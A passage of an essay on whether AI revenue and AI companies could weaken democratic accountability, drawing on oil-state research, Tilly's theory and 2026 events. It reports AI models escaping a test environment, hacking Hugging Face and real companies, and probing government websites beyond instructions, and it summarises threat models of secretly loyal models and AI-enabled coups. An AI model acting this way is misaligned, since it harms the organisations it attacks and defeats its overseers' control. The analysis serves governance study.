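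Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500 worth.

Andersen and Ross also criticised the comparison of oil countries with their own past, because it leaves out countries without oil. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic over the same years. The oil states' gains therefore don't rule out an oil curse, since oil may still have slowed them.

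The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Andersen and Ross estimated how a country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 100 changes over five years when oil income rises by one standard deviation, or about $2,600 per person. The score falls by one point if the effect of oil changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. They think both figures understate the effect on autocracies, because the model averages autocracies together with democracies, which oil does not seem to harm.

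Andersen and Ross's finding fits Tilly's theory well, because the oil had been in the ground all along and the main change in the 1970s was that governments received the money. However, they admit that they lack the data to prove that nationalisation was the cause. Much else changed around 1980, including the start of a wave of democratisation elsewhere. Their results also cannot show whether autocrats survive because they tax less, as Tilly's argument mainly requires, or because they spend more on their supporters.

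*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise, offers a different explanation. In this account, rich people fear democracy less when they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then cannot tax it very heavily. Nobody can move an oil field, so its owners have more to lose from an election. On this view, oil countries stay autocratic because their elites fear redistribution, and whether ordinary people pay tax matters less.

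### A tax experiment in Congo

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) reports an experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo that directly tested the link between taxation and political demands. The provincial government was starting to collect property tax in a large city, and the campaign covered a randomly chosen subset of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. For most residents of the taxed neighbourhoods, it was the first time the state had registered them or asked them to pay a formal tax.

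In the taxed neighbourhoods 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent in the others. Weigel then measured whether residents attended the government's town hall meetings or submitted an evaluation of its performance. Participation was about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, which implies roughly 21 per cent compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. Taking part cost people, on average, about as much as their household earned in a day, and residents of taxed neighbourhoods spent 43 per cent more on it than others did. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods also came to believe that the government collected more money, lost less of it on the way and had a greater duty to provide public goods.

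The tax was assigned at random, so lasting differences between neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain the result. It is less clear that paying the tax changed people's behaviour. If only those who paid had responded, over 40 per cent of them would have had to start participating because of the tax. It is more likely that some people who never paid also responded, either because the state had asked them for money or because its officials had visited them for the first time.

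The experiment also covers only half of Tilly's bargain. It shows that citizens demanded more of a say when the government tried to tax them, but not that the government gave them one. Concessions would take longer to appear, and the provincial government may not yet depend on the tax enough to make any, since it collects from one owner in nine.

### From oil to artificial intelligence

If AI systems do most of the work in an economy, the companies that own them will earn much of its income, and governments will collect much of their revenue from those companies. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this future to a rentier state. They argue that advanced AI, like oil, takes enormous capital to develop, and that a few companies and governments are likely to control it.

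According to one argument, governments look after people because citizens pay taxes and can remove rulers by voting or rebelling. A government that taxes a varied economy therefore gains from schools, roads and fair courts, which make people more productive. Once AI can do people's work more cheaply, that spending no longer brings in revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay for schools.

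Drago and Laine expect AI's effect to be stronger than oil's. An oil state's wells will run dry or its buyers will turn to other fuels, so it has some reason to train its people for other work. Saudi Arabia has been trying to diversify for this reason. AI would not run out. Oil states also need people to run the rest of the economy, the army and the ministries, but AI could eventually replace many of them.

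Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's rulers expanded public services, and child mortality there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and 109 infants per thousand died in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, which they say pushed most of the Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can withdraw such concessions once the threat has passed, and that AI would make revolts easier to detect.

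Oman also shows that a government can spend generously on its people without answering to them, since it did so while remaining an absolute monarchy. A state that lives on AI revenue could likewise pay every citizen a comfortable income and still ignore what they want. Drago and Laine concentrate on whether governments would keep investing in people, which is easy to confuse with the subject of Tilly's theory, whether governments would keep answering to them.

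*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) comes closer to Tilly's question and cites his earlier work. It argues that people influence institutions deliberately, as when they vote or boycott a company, and also because governments, companies and cultures cannot function without human work and cooperation. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. This influence comes partly from the state's need for taxes, and also from soldiers' ability to refuse orders and officials' ability to use their judgement.

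Citizens can lose this influence without anyone plotting a takeover. Companies that replace workers with AI make more money and can use it to lobby for policies that favour further replacement. Governments that automate may seem to improve, with less crime, less petty corruption and higher tax revenue, while citizens have less and less effect on government decisions. Kulveit and colleagues go further than Drago and Laine, arguing that the people at the top might eventually lose control as well, because they too would depend on systems they could not understand. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

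### How much revenue comes from wages

American workers' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Kulveit and colleagues had described labour's share as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for more than a century.

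AI cannot have caused most of the fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that workers' share is also at a record low on another official measure. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said in a speech that this share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, long before today's AI systems existed (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

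A falling labour share makes a government less dependent on workers, but only slowly. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, break a government's budget into parts that can show this. If *s* is labour's share of income, and the tax rates on labour and capital are *t*<sub>L</sub> and *t*<sub>K</sub>, then the revenue from these two taxes, as a share of income, is

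*t*<sub>L</sub> × *s* + *t*<sub>K</sub> × (1 − *s*).

Suppose a government taxes wages at 35 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent, both invented rates. If labour receives 60 per cent of all income, the tax on wages raises 0.35 × 0.60 = 21 per cent of all income and the tax on capital raises 0.20 × 0.40 = 8 per cent. Wages therefore supply 21/29, or 72 per cent, of this revenue.

| Labour's share of income | Tax from wages (% of income) | Tax from capital (% of income) | Wages' share of this revenue |
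|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.0 | 8.0 | 72% |
| 49.6% (United States, third quarter of 2026) | 17.4 | 10.1 | 63% |
| 30% | 10.5 | 14.0 | 43% |
| 16% | 5.6 | 16.8 | 25% |

In the last row, capital supplies 75 per cent of revenue, the share that Drago and Laine report for oil in Saudi Arabia. At these rates, labour's share of income would have to fall to less than a third of its present American level before the government depended on capital as heavily as the Saudi government depends on oil.

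Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because many citizens own capital. If most people held shares in AI companies through their pensions, a tax on those companies would still be a tax on voters. People would also go on paying sales taxes, which the example leaves out, but those living on a government allowance would only be returning the government's own money, and could not put much pressure on it by refusing.

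Total revenue also falls from 29 to 22.4 per cent of income, because the government taxes capital more lightly. Bastani and colleagues studied this problem in a model of the European Union. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12 per cent larger. The deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of value added if public services keep up with demand, but it shrinks by 1.5 points if governments hold services at their present level. If foreigners supply and own the additional capital, the deficit rises even when services stay fixed, because much of the income leaves the country.

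These results suggest that many governments would run short of money before they became the AI-rich states that Drago and Laine describe. By Tilly's reasoning, the shortage would give them more reason to bargain with whoever could pay. Automation could therefore increase taxpayers' influence for a time, especially in countries that buy their AI from abroad.

### Norway, and the power of a vote

The most obvious objection to the argument is that citizens in a democracy can dismiss a government whether or not it needs their money. A government that drew all its revenue from AI companies would still lose office if it lost an election, and courts could still strike down its unlawful orders.

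The evidence on oil supports this objection. Andersen and Ross report that oil income makes autocracies less likely to become democratic but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse.

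Norway is the best-known case. Its government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest and competent bureaucracy, a sound legal system and a critical press. This fits the finding that impartial officials help democracies to survive. But Norway's example gives little reassurance to countries that lack such officials and may have only a few years to acquire them.

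The governments of Norway and the other oil democracies in these studies still need their citizens for most of their revenue and for nearly everything else they do, so none of them shows what happens to elections when rulers don't need people at all. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to continue but lose its effect, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them, draft the laws and carry them out. They give no historical example and say there could not be one. But a democracy would enter such a period with working elections and courts, which voters could use to protect their influence while they still had plenty of it.

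*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends that governments tax AI companies on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and pass the law early, before they lose their reason to. The tax could pay for public services, but it would speed up the shift the paper warns about, because the state would come to depend on AI companies instead of workers for revenue. The paper also overstates the danger when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A token tax would do more for accountability if the law gave citizens a right to the proceeds that a later government could not easily revoke.

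### Bargaining with a few companies

A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would still have to bargain for the resources it needs to govern, because these companies, unlike oil fields, can lobby, threaten to leave or withhold their services. It would probably offer them favourable laws in return for revenue. In Tilly's terms, consultation would still be binding but much less broad and equal. The early Dutch Republic, whose lenders also governed it, worked in a similar way.

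How much AI companies could demand from a government depends partly on whether they can escape its taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested the common warning that AI companies will shrink or move away if taxed. In its simulation, output fell to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level when companies could respond by supplying less AI. This response reduced tax revenue by 5 to 25 per cent, but revenue still rose with every increase in the tax rate. Moving data centres abroad helped companies avoid a tax on the companies themselves in the United States, where the leading providers are based, but not a tax on the value of AI used within a country.

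These results suggest that governments would have more bargaining power than the companies' warnings imply, and that the United States might have less than the countries that buy its AI. But Von Knebel's point about movable wealth implies that if AI companies could not leave, their owners would have more reason to fear voters and oppose democracy, as the owners of oil fields do.

Governments could also nationalise AI companies, as they did oil companies in the 1970s. A state that took over its main AI companies would no longer need to bargain with their owners and would control the source of its own revenue. An autocratic government in that position would resemble the oil states after nationalisation, which became democratic much less often than other countries. An established democracy might remain accountable to its citizens, as Norway has, provided they could still remove the people in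 charge.

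## The case that AI companies are becoming powers only a capable state can check

A government can tax or nationalise an AI company only while it can make the company obey. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how one company could become powerful enough to refuse.

She compares AI to the cars that police need to catch criminals who drive. AI systems can already find flaws in a huge range of important software, so developers need AI to find and repair the flaws first. If AI makes fraud faster and subtler, auditors will need it too. If some countries run their armed forces with AI, others will have to do the same. This would make states dependent on AI, but not on a single supplier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, so a government that falls out with one can turn to another.

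### How a lead of three months could grow

Cotra thinks this choice could disappear once AI does most AI research. Each model would help build the next, so progress would accelerate, and a three-month lead would represent much more progress than it does now.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, give an example of such acceleration. They assume that AI algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that after a year a company needs a third of the computing to train an equally good model. They then suppose that a company sets an AI system to work on its own research, and the yearly gain rises from threefold to ninefold. The time *t*, in years, that the company needs for what used to be a year's progress is given by

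9<sup>*t*</sup> = 3, so *t* = 0.5.

A year's progress now takes six months, so research has doubled in speed. The table extends the example to a company with a three-month lead, assuming its rival follows the same path three months later. The tenfold speed is an invented figure.

| Speed of research | Three-month lead, measured in progress at the old speed | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
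| Normal | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| Doubled | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| Tenfold | 30 months | 15.6 times |

The evidence from 2026 fits the middle row. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI's help.

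A doubling would not leave rivals helpless. Cotra's argument needs something closer to the last row, and she accepts that it depends heavily on how fast the feedback is. Research also needs chips for experiments, and a company cannot copy chips the way it copies software. Rivals can catch up by hiring the leader's staff or by training their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, though the second method fails if the leader stops selling its best model.

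Cotra sees two ways a company that pulled far ahead of its rivals could gain power over a state. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces until they relied on it completely. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, those agencies would be as compromised as if foreign double agents ran them. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

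### Models that outsiders cannot see

Stix and colleagues explain why a company might reserve its best model for internal deployment, which means making it available only within the company that developed it. AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more in the company's own laboratory than on the market. Selling the model would also give competitors the same help.

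Some companies have already used models privately for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Such delays leave time for safety testing, so they are weak evidence that a company is seeking power. But they show that a model can exist for months before the public knows about it.

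Outsiders might miss a much bigger advance if it came from better software. Governments can notice a new data centre from its chip orders and demand for electricity, but better software may need neither. Safeguards may also be weaker inside the company, where researchers experiment with "helpful-only" models that comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to such a system. They could run cyber operations or sway public opinion without the many human accomplices that coups have required, any of whom might refuse or talk.

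The company would then have abilities that traditionally belonged to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis, but no voters or constitution to restrain their use. Stix and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case and admit they have little information about what companies do internally.

In 2026, OpenAI let a limited number of staff use a model it had trained for long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, and the public learned of the failures because the company chose to publish *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

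### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra first considers keeping several companies at the same level, so that none becomes indispensable. She doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a closer race would leave each company less time to make its models safe. She prefers two other rules.

One proposal would require a company to sell outsiders any model that it uses internally. A government could then defend itself with the same AI that the company had, and auditors and rivals could see how capable that AI was. A company that thought a model too dangerous to sell would also have to stop using it internally.

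This rule would also give criminals and hostile states access to powerful models, unless it let companies refuse some buyers. Buyers still would not be equal to the seller, because a company with most of the chips could run a million copies of a model while its customers could afford a thousand. The company could also sell a version with safeguards and keep a helpful-only version for itself, so the rule would have to specify whether the two count as the same model.

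Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. A model trained to obey the law might refuse to help its maker deceive an inspector or break into a ministry's computers. The rule is less useful where no law applies, and many of the abilities in question are too new for any legislature to have considered. It also gives more power to whoever makes the law, and one of Cotra's readers replied that governments were more likely to take over AI companies than to be overpowered by them.

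Cotra notes that both rules need a third party to verify compliance. It would have to know which models a company was running, examine how they had been trained and impose a penalty if the company had cheated. A private auditor could do some of this if invited, but only a state can enter a building against the owner's wishes. Cotra's remedies therefore depend on the administrative and coercive capacity that Tilly thought democracy needed.

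### Who decides when to stop

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most advanced models, and each decided for itself when to stop and restart.

In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's models had earlier broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that framework, applies it and was planning to revise it.

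A second halt followed in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It later explained that a research model had exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet.

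OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced three weeks later that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The only condition for restarting was the company's own confidence, yet outsiders soon found remaining weaknesses. These may have been minor, so they don't prove that OpenAI restarted too early.

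OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that September. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), a standard OpenAI had set itself. On the same day, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, and it was working on the framework for that documentation itself.

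Anthropic paused some training in early September after its models hacked real companies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). This wait is a mild, voluntary limit on the feedback that worries Cotra.

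A six-week pause in pretraining is a real concession if, as Amodei says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also hard to verify, and two readers who commented on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, had no means of doing so. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now move on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. The other thought that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause.

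Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and they may be able to check such things. In Bovens's terms, they can question the company and judge it, but they cannot penalise it. Investors could, but Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement.

Amodei himself thinks that voluntary action is not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies let AI improve AI. He also wants the law to block the training of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that American states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and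 that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responded to Amodei's earlier essay on the subject. Karpf agreed that competition makes the risks worse, but objected to leaving the pace of AI to an industry that profits from it, and in particular to the company that was winning. His objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a later chief executive could drop the waiting period and no citizen would have a right to complain.

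### Money and lobbying

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest on record. Karpf reports that the company had estimated its total addressable market, the revenue available if it won every possible customer, at $30 trillion. That is about a quarter of annual world output, though companies about to sell shares have a strong incentive to estimate high.

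Actual revenue is far smaller. A forum post, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. The higher figure is about 0.04 per cent of world output, which is above $110 trillion. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output.

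Revenue that grows from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months is rising by about 39 per cent a month, and at that pace it would pass 1 per cent of world output in less than ten more months. Growth like this rarely lasts, because a company runs out of customers, chips or electricity. But the figures explain why Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers it "strikingly plausible" that a single company could do so, though less likely than a country.

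The companies have spent comparatively little on direct lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on US federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024. Larger sums have gone into elections. In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours more regulation.

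This money can buy a lot of influence, but it also shows that the companies still have to persuade politicians and voters rather than coerce them. The two companies' money also went to opposing sides, so they were not acting as a bloc.

### Whether AI companies are autonomous power centres

Tilly counted Russia's oligarchs, whose power came from banks, oil and television, as autonomous power centres. By that standard, AI companies could qualify even though they have no soldiers.

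AI companies control something that other people increasingly depend on, as the oligarchs did. They also make decisions that affect the public without going through public politics. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, but neither those organisations nor any voter or legislator had a say in whether training should resume on 1 October. The agents' break-ins also suggest that the companies own coercive tools, although there is no sign that either company has deliberately used them to threaten anyone.

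The companies, however, depend heavily on the state. They need courts to enforce their contracts and protect their secrets, and public grids to supply their electricity. Their chips come from a few manufacturers whose sales governments can restrict. Their data centres are large, fixed and easy to find. The state is also an important customer, and it can punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might tell governments about their internal models in exchange for energy and better security. Tilly thought rulers became answerable through similar bargains, though in this case the company would answer to the state.

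Laws in Europe and some American states already impose duties on AI companies. OpenAI, for instance, now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework that covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act.

On this evidence, AI companies were not autonomous power centres at the end of 2026. They had wide freedom over training and internal use mainly because governments had not tried to take it away. As Hanson and Sigman warn, a state that holds back may look like one that is unable to act. The Russian oligarchs also looked powerful until the government arrested one of them.

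### China against Ant and Alibaba

China's government confronted the country's technology companies in 2020. Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. Its affiliate Alibaba owned China's largest online marketplaces. On 24 October, Jack Ma, the founder of both, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" and that regulators were stifling innovation.

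Ant was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest offering up to that time. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

On 24 December the market regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba for pressing merchants to sell only on its platforms. On 10 April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), equal to 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China. Two days later Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 per cent. Regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan that July.

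Money, data and a billion users did not protect either company from a state that controlled the stock exchange, the licences and the police. The state got its way without having to shut down Alipay.

The regulators had defensible reasons for some of this. Ant kept on its own books only about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged, so banks would have borne most of the losses. Merchants also gained the freedom to sell elsewhere. But citizens gained no new say over the regulators. Alibaba accepted the fine without an appeal, so no court examined it. Freedom House gave China 9 out of 100 for both 2020 and 2021. As in Russia, a capable state had removed a rival power without becoming subject to public politics.

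Democracies usually move more slowly. The US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search four days before Ma's speech. A court ruled against the company in August 2024 and set remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the suit began. China fined Alibaba less than six months after the speech. Some of the American delay was protection in Tilly's sense, because Google could make its case to a judge the government did not control.

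AI could make such delays more damaging. If research ran ten times as fast as before, the five and a half months between Ma's speech and the fine would contain more than four years' worth of progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

The Chinese case also differs from the situation Cotra fears most, because China's army did not run on Ant's software and its regulators did not need Ant's help to investigate the company.

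### How to tell that a company had escaped

The clearest sign that AI companies had become such powers would be a government trying and failing to enforce a lawful order against one. Suppose a court told a company to stop using a model internally, the company carried on, and officials could not cut off its data centres without disabling their own hospitals or air defences. The company would then be an autonomous power centre on any reading of Tilly.

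An open clash like this might never happen, because a government that depended so heavily on the company would have good reason not to give the order. Earlier signs would be easier to miss. Officials might drop a penalty because an agency could not work without the company's systems. The government might have no second supplier, or be unable to run the model without the company's engineers. Its inspectors might need the company's AI to examine that same AI. Cotra imagines people relying on Claude, Anthropic's model, to protect them from Claude in this way.

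Officials could test their dependence on an AI company directly by running essential services for a week without its models. A high share price would not show that the company had become a power only a capable state can check. Neither would a successful campaign against a bill, since the next legislature could pass it, or refusing a government contract, if the government could buy from someone else.

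## The case that AI makes the capable state the greater danger

A company that wanted to coerce a country would first have to build or capture an armed force. A government already has one, along with courts, prisons, tax records and the legal authority to use them. People who fear the state more than the companies argue that its dependence on human staff has greatly restrained it, and that AI could end this dependence.

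### Orders that people can refuse

A president who wants to fire on a crowd needs generals and soldiers to carry out the order, and one who wants to stop paying opponents' pensions needs clerks. Any of these people can refuse, stall, warn the victims or talk to a journalist, and a ruler who expects this will often not give the order. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops did not storm the building where Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

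The intelligence curse concerns a state's need for its people's money, while this argument concerns its need for their obedience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal order needs the cooperation of twenty commanders, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty obey is

0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent.

Suppose that twenty copies of one AI model hold those posts. Identical copies will probably all respond in the same way, so if the model has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the order has about a 90 per cent chance of being carried out. Real officers watch one another and often obey or refuse together, so the figure for human officers understates the chance that a disciplined army would carry out the order. But a ruler still has to win over many people with different consciences and fears, and copying a model removes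 that variety.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. It argues that a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI company could use such systems to seize power, even in an established democracy, and it identifies three dangers.

The first danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with systems trained to obey the president personally, and could defend each replacement as a way to save money. The second danger, hidden loyalty, is harder to oppose. An AI system might do its official job well for years while secretly serving whoever had tampered with its training, and it could pass that loyalty on if it helped build its successors. The third danger is exclusive access. If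 a few people control the strongest AI, the legislators, judges and rival agencies who would normally notice a plot have to work with weaker tools.

A coup of this kind need not involve military force. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists an elected leader using AI to dismantle checks and balances as one route to power. Impartial administration seems to have protected democracies best against this kind of takeover, but an AI clerk could treat every citizen alike and still change its behaviour as soon as its instructions changed. It would be impartial in the sense that the statistical studies measured, but would lack the independence that may have made impartiality useful.

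No government has yet carried out such a coup, and people still command and staff the world's armies. The argument is also a weaker reason than it seems to fear states more than companies, because the secretly loyal models could serve the company that supplied them, as Cotra fears. *AI-enabled coups* is therefore best read as a warning about whoever controls the systems that replace soldiers and officials.

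### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best-known evidence on AI and unrest comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues combined government purchasing records with news reports of unrest and found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area.

To judge whether police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but cannot be changed by the purchases. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The firms that won police contracts also went on to develop more software, for both commercial customers and the government. Repression and innovation therefore seem to have supported each other, contrary to the common hope that autocracies would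 stifle advanced technology.

This test of effectiveness is indirect, because places that bought more cameras may also have tightened policing in other ways. The data also cannot show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because the police had arrested the organisers. In later work on trade, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of unrest. That shows demand outside China, but not that the technology worked there.

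The Chinese results are a poor guide to how far surveillance could go, because the systems there matched faces and left officers to decide what to do about a match. Newer AI can also read messages, interpret video and connect records that agencies hold separately. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives the example of street cameras. Police now mostly review footage after someone reports a crime, but an AI model could analyse every feed continuously.

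### Towards a despotic state or an absent one

Bullock and colleagues ask what would happen to the narrow corridor between a despotic and an absent state if governments had artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They expect it to change government at three levels.

AI agents would take over individual decisions that now depend on an official's judgement. This could make government fairer. The US tax authority has a high audit rate for poor families who claim a certain tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its crude software to check. Better AI could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But a court cannot punish an AI agent as it can a corrupt official, and if many agencies use the same model, one flaw can produce the same bad decision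 in all of them.

Bullock and colleagues expect agencies to shift towards a structure in which a central system makes most decisions and few officials deal with the public. A handful of people at the top would then direct the decisions that thousands of officials used to make, unless someone deliberately builds in other sources of control.

The third level is democratic feedback, the ways citizens tell a government what they want. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", AI models that imitate a citizen's political preferences and could answer consultations or even vote on that person's behalf. A government could use them to learn what people want more often than it can through elections. But the twins could be inaccurate or manipulated, and people might stop taking part in politics themselves. In Tilly's terms, a government that polled millions of digital twins would be consulting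 broadly, but nothing would bind it to act on the answers.

Cheap monitoring also changes how harsh a law is in practice. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Police rarely enforce the law against this, and legislators set penalties on that assumption. Suppose a driver does it once a day, the fine is $100 and the police catch one instance in 2,000. The driver pays an average of about $18 a year, but would pay $36,500 if the police caught every instance.

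Bullock and colleagues worry that perfect enforcement would be oppressive, though they think it could push legislators to repeal bad laws. Selective enforcement may be the greater threat to democracy. If almost everyone breaks some rule and the state has a record of it, officials can prosecute a troublesome journalist for a real offence that they ignore in everyone else.

The same technology could instead leave the state too weak to govern. If individuals and private groups adopt AI faster than governments do, they could hide money in structures that tax inspectors cannot trace, create false identities or coordinate an insurgency. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any regulator could track. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate which outcome is likelier, but much depends on who adopts AI faster.

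A country could also have both problems, as Mann's account of state power suggests. Its government could use AI to find every unlicensed street trader and still be unable to inspect the company that supplied the AI.

### Surveillance and trust networks

Tilly did not write about AI, but his theory of trust networks suggests an effect of surveillance that would not show up in studies of protest. In his account, democracy needs these networks to rely on the state but remain able to withhold cooperation.

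AI surveillance could make that reliance riskier. A woman who registers her marriage, banks her savings and sends her children to a state school leaves a record each time. If an AI system can combine those records with her messages and movements, dealing with the state exposes her whole network. Tilly's argument suggests that some people would withdraw by settling disputes through relatives, saving in cash or cryptocurrency and avoiding public clinics. Others would be unable to withdraw, because cameras and phone records would cover them anyway. The state would then have absorbed their networks, which Tilly considered as harmful to democracy as leaving them outside.

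This inference depends heavily on how well people are protected from misuse of their data. Norwegians live with extensive government records and have not retreated from public life, presumably because they expect courts and officials to limit how anyone uses the data. Researchers could test this by checking whether people used public courts, clinics and banks less after a city introduced AI surveillance, and whether the drop was smaller where independent courts had restricted the surveillance.

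### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

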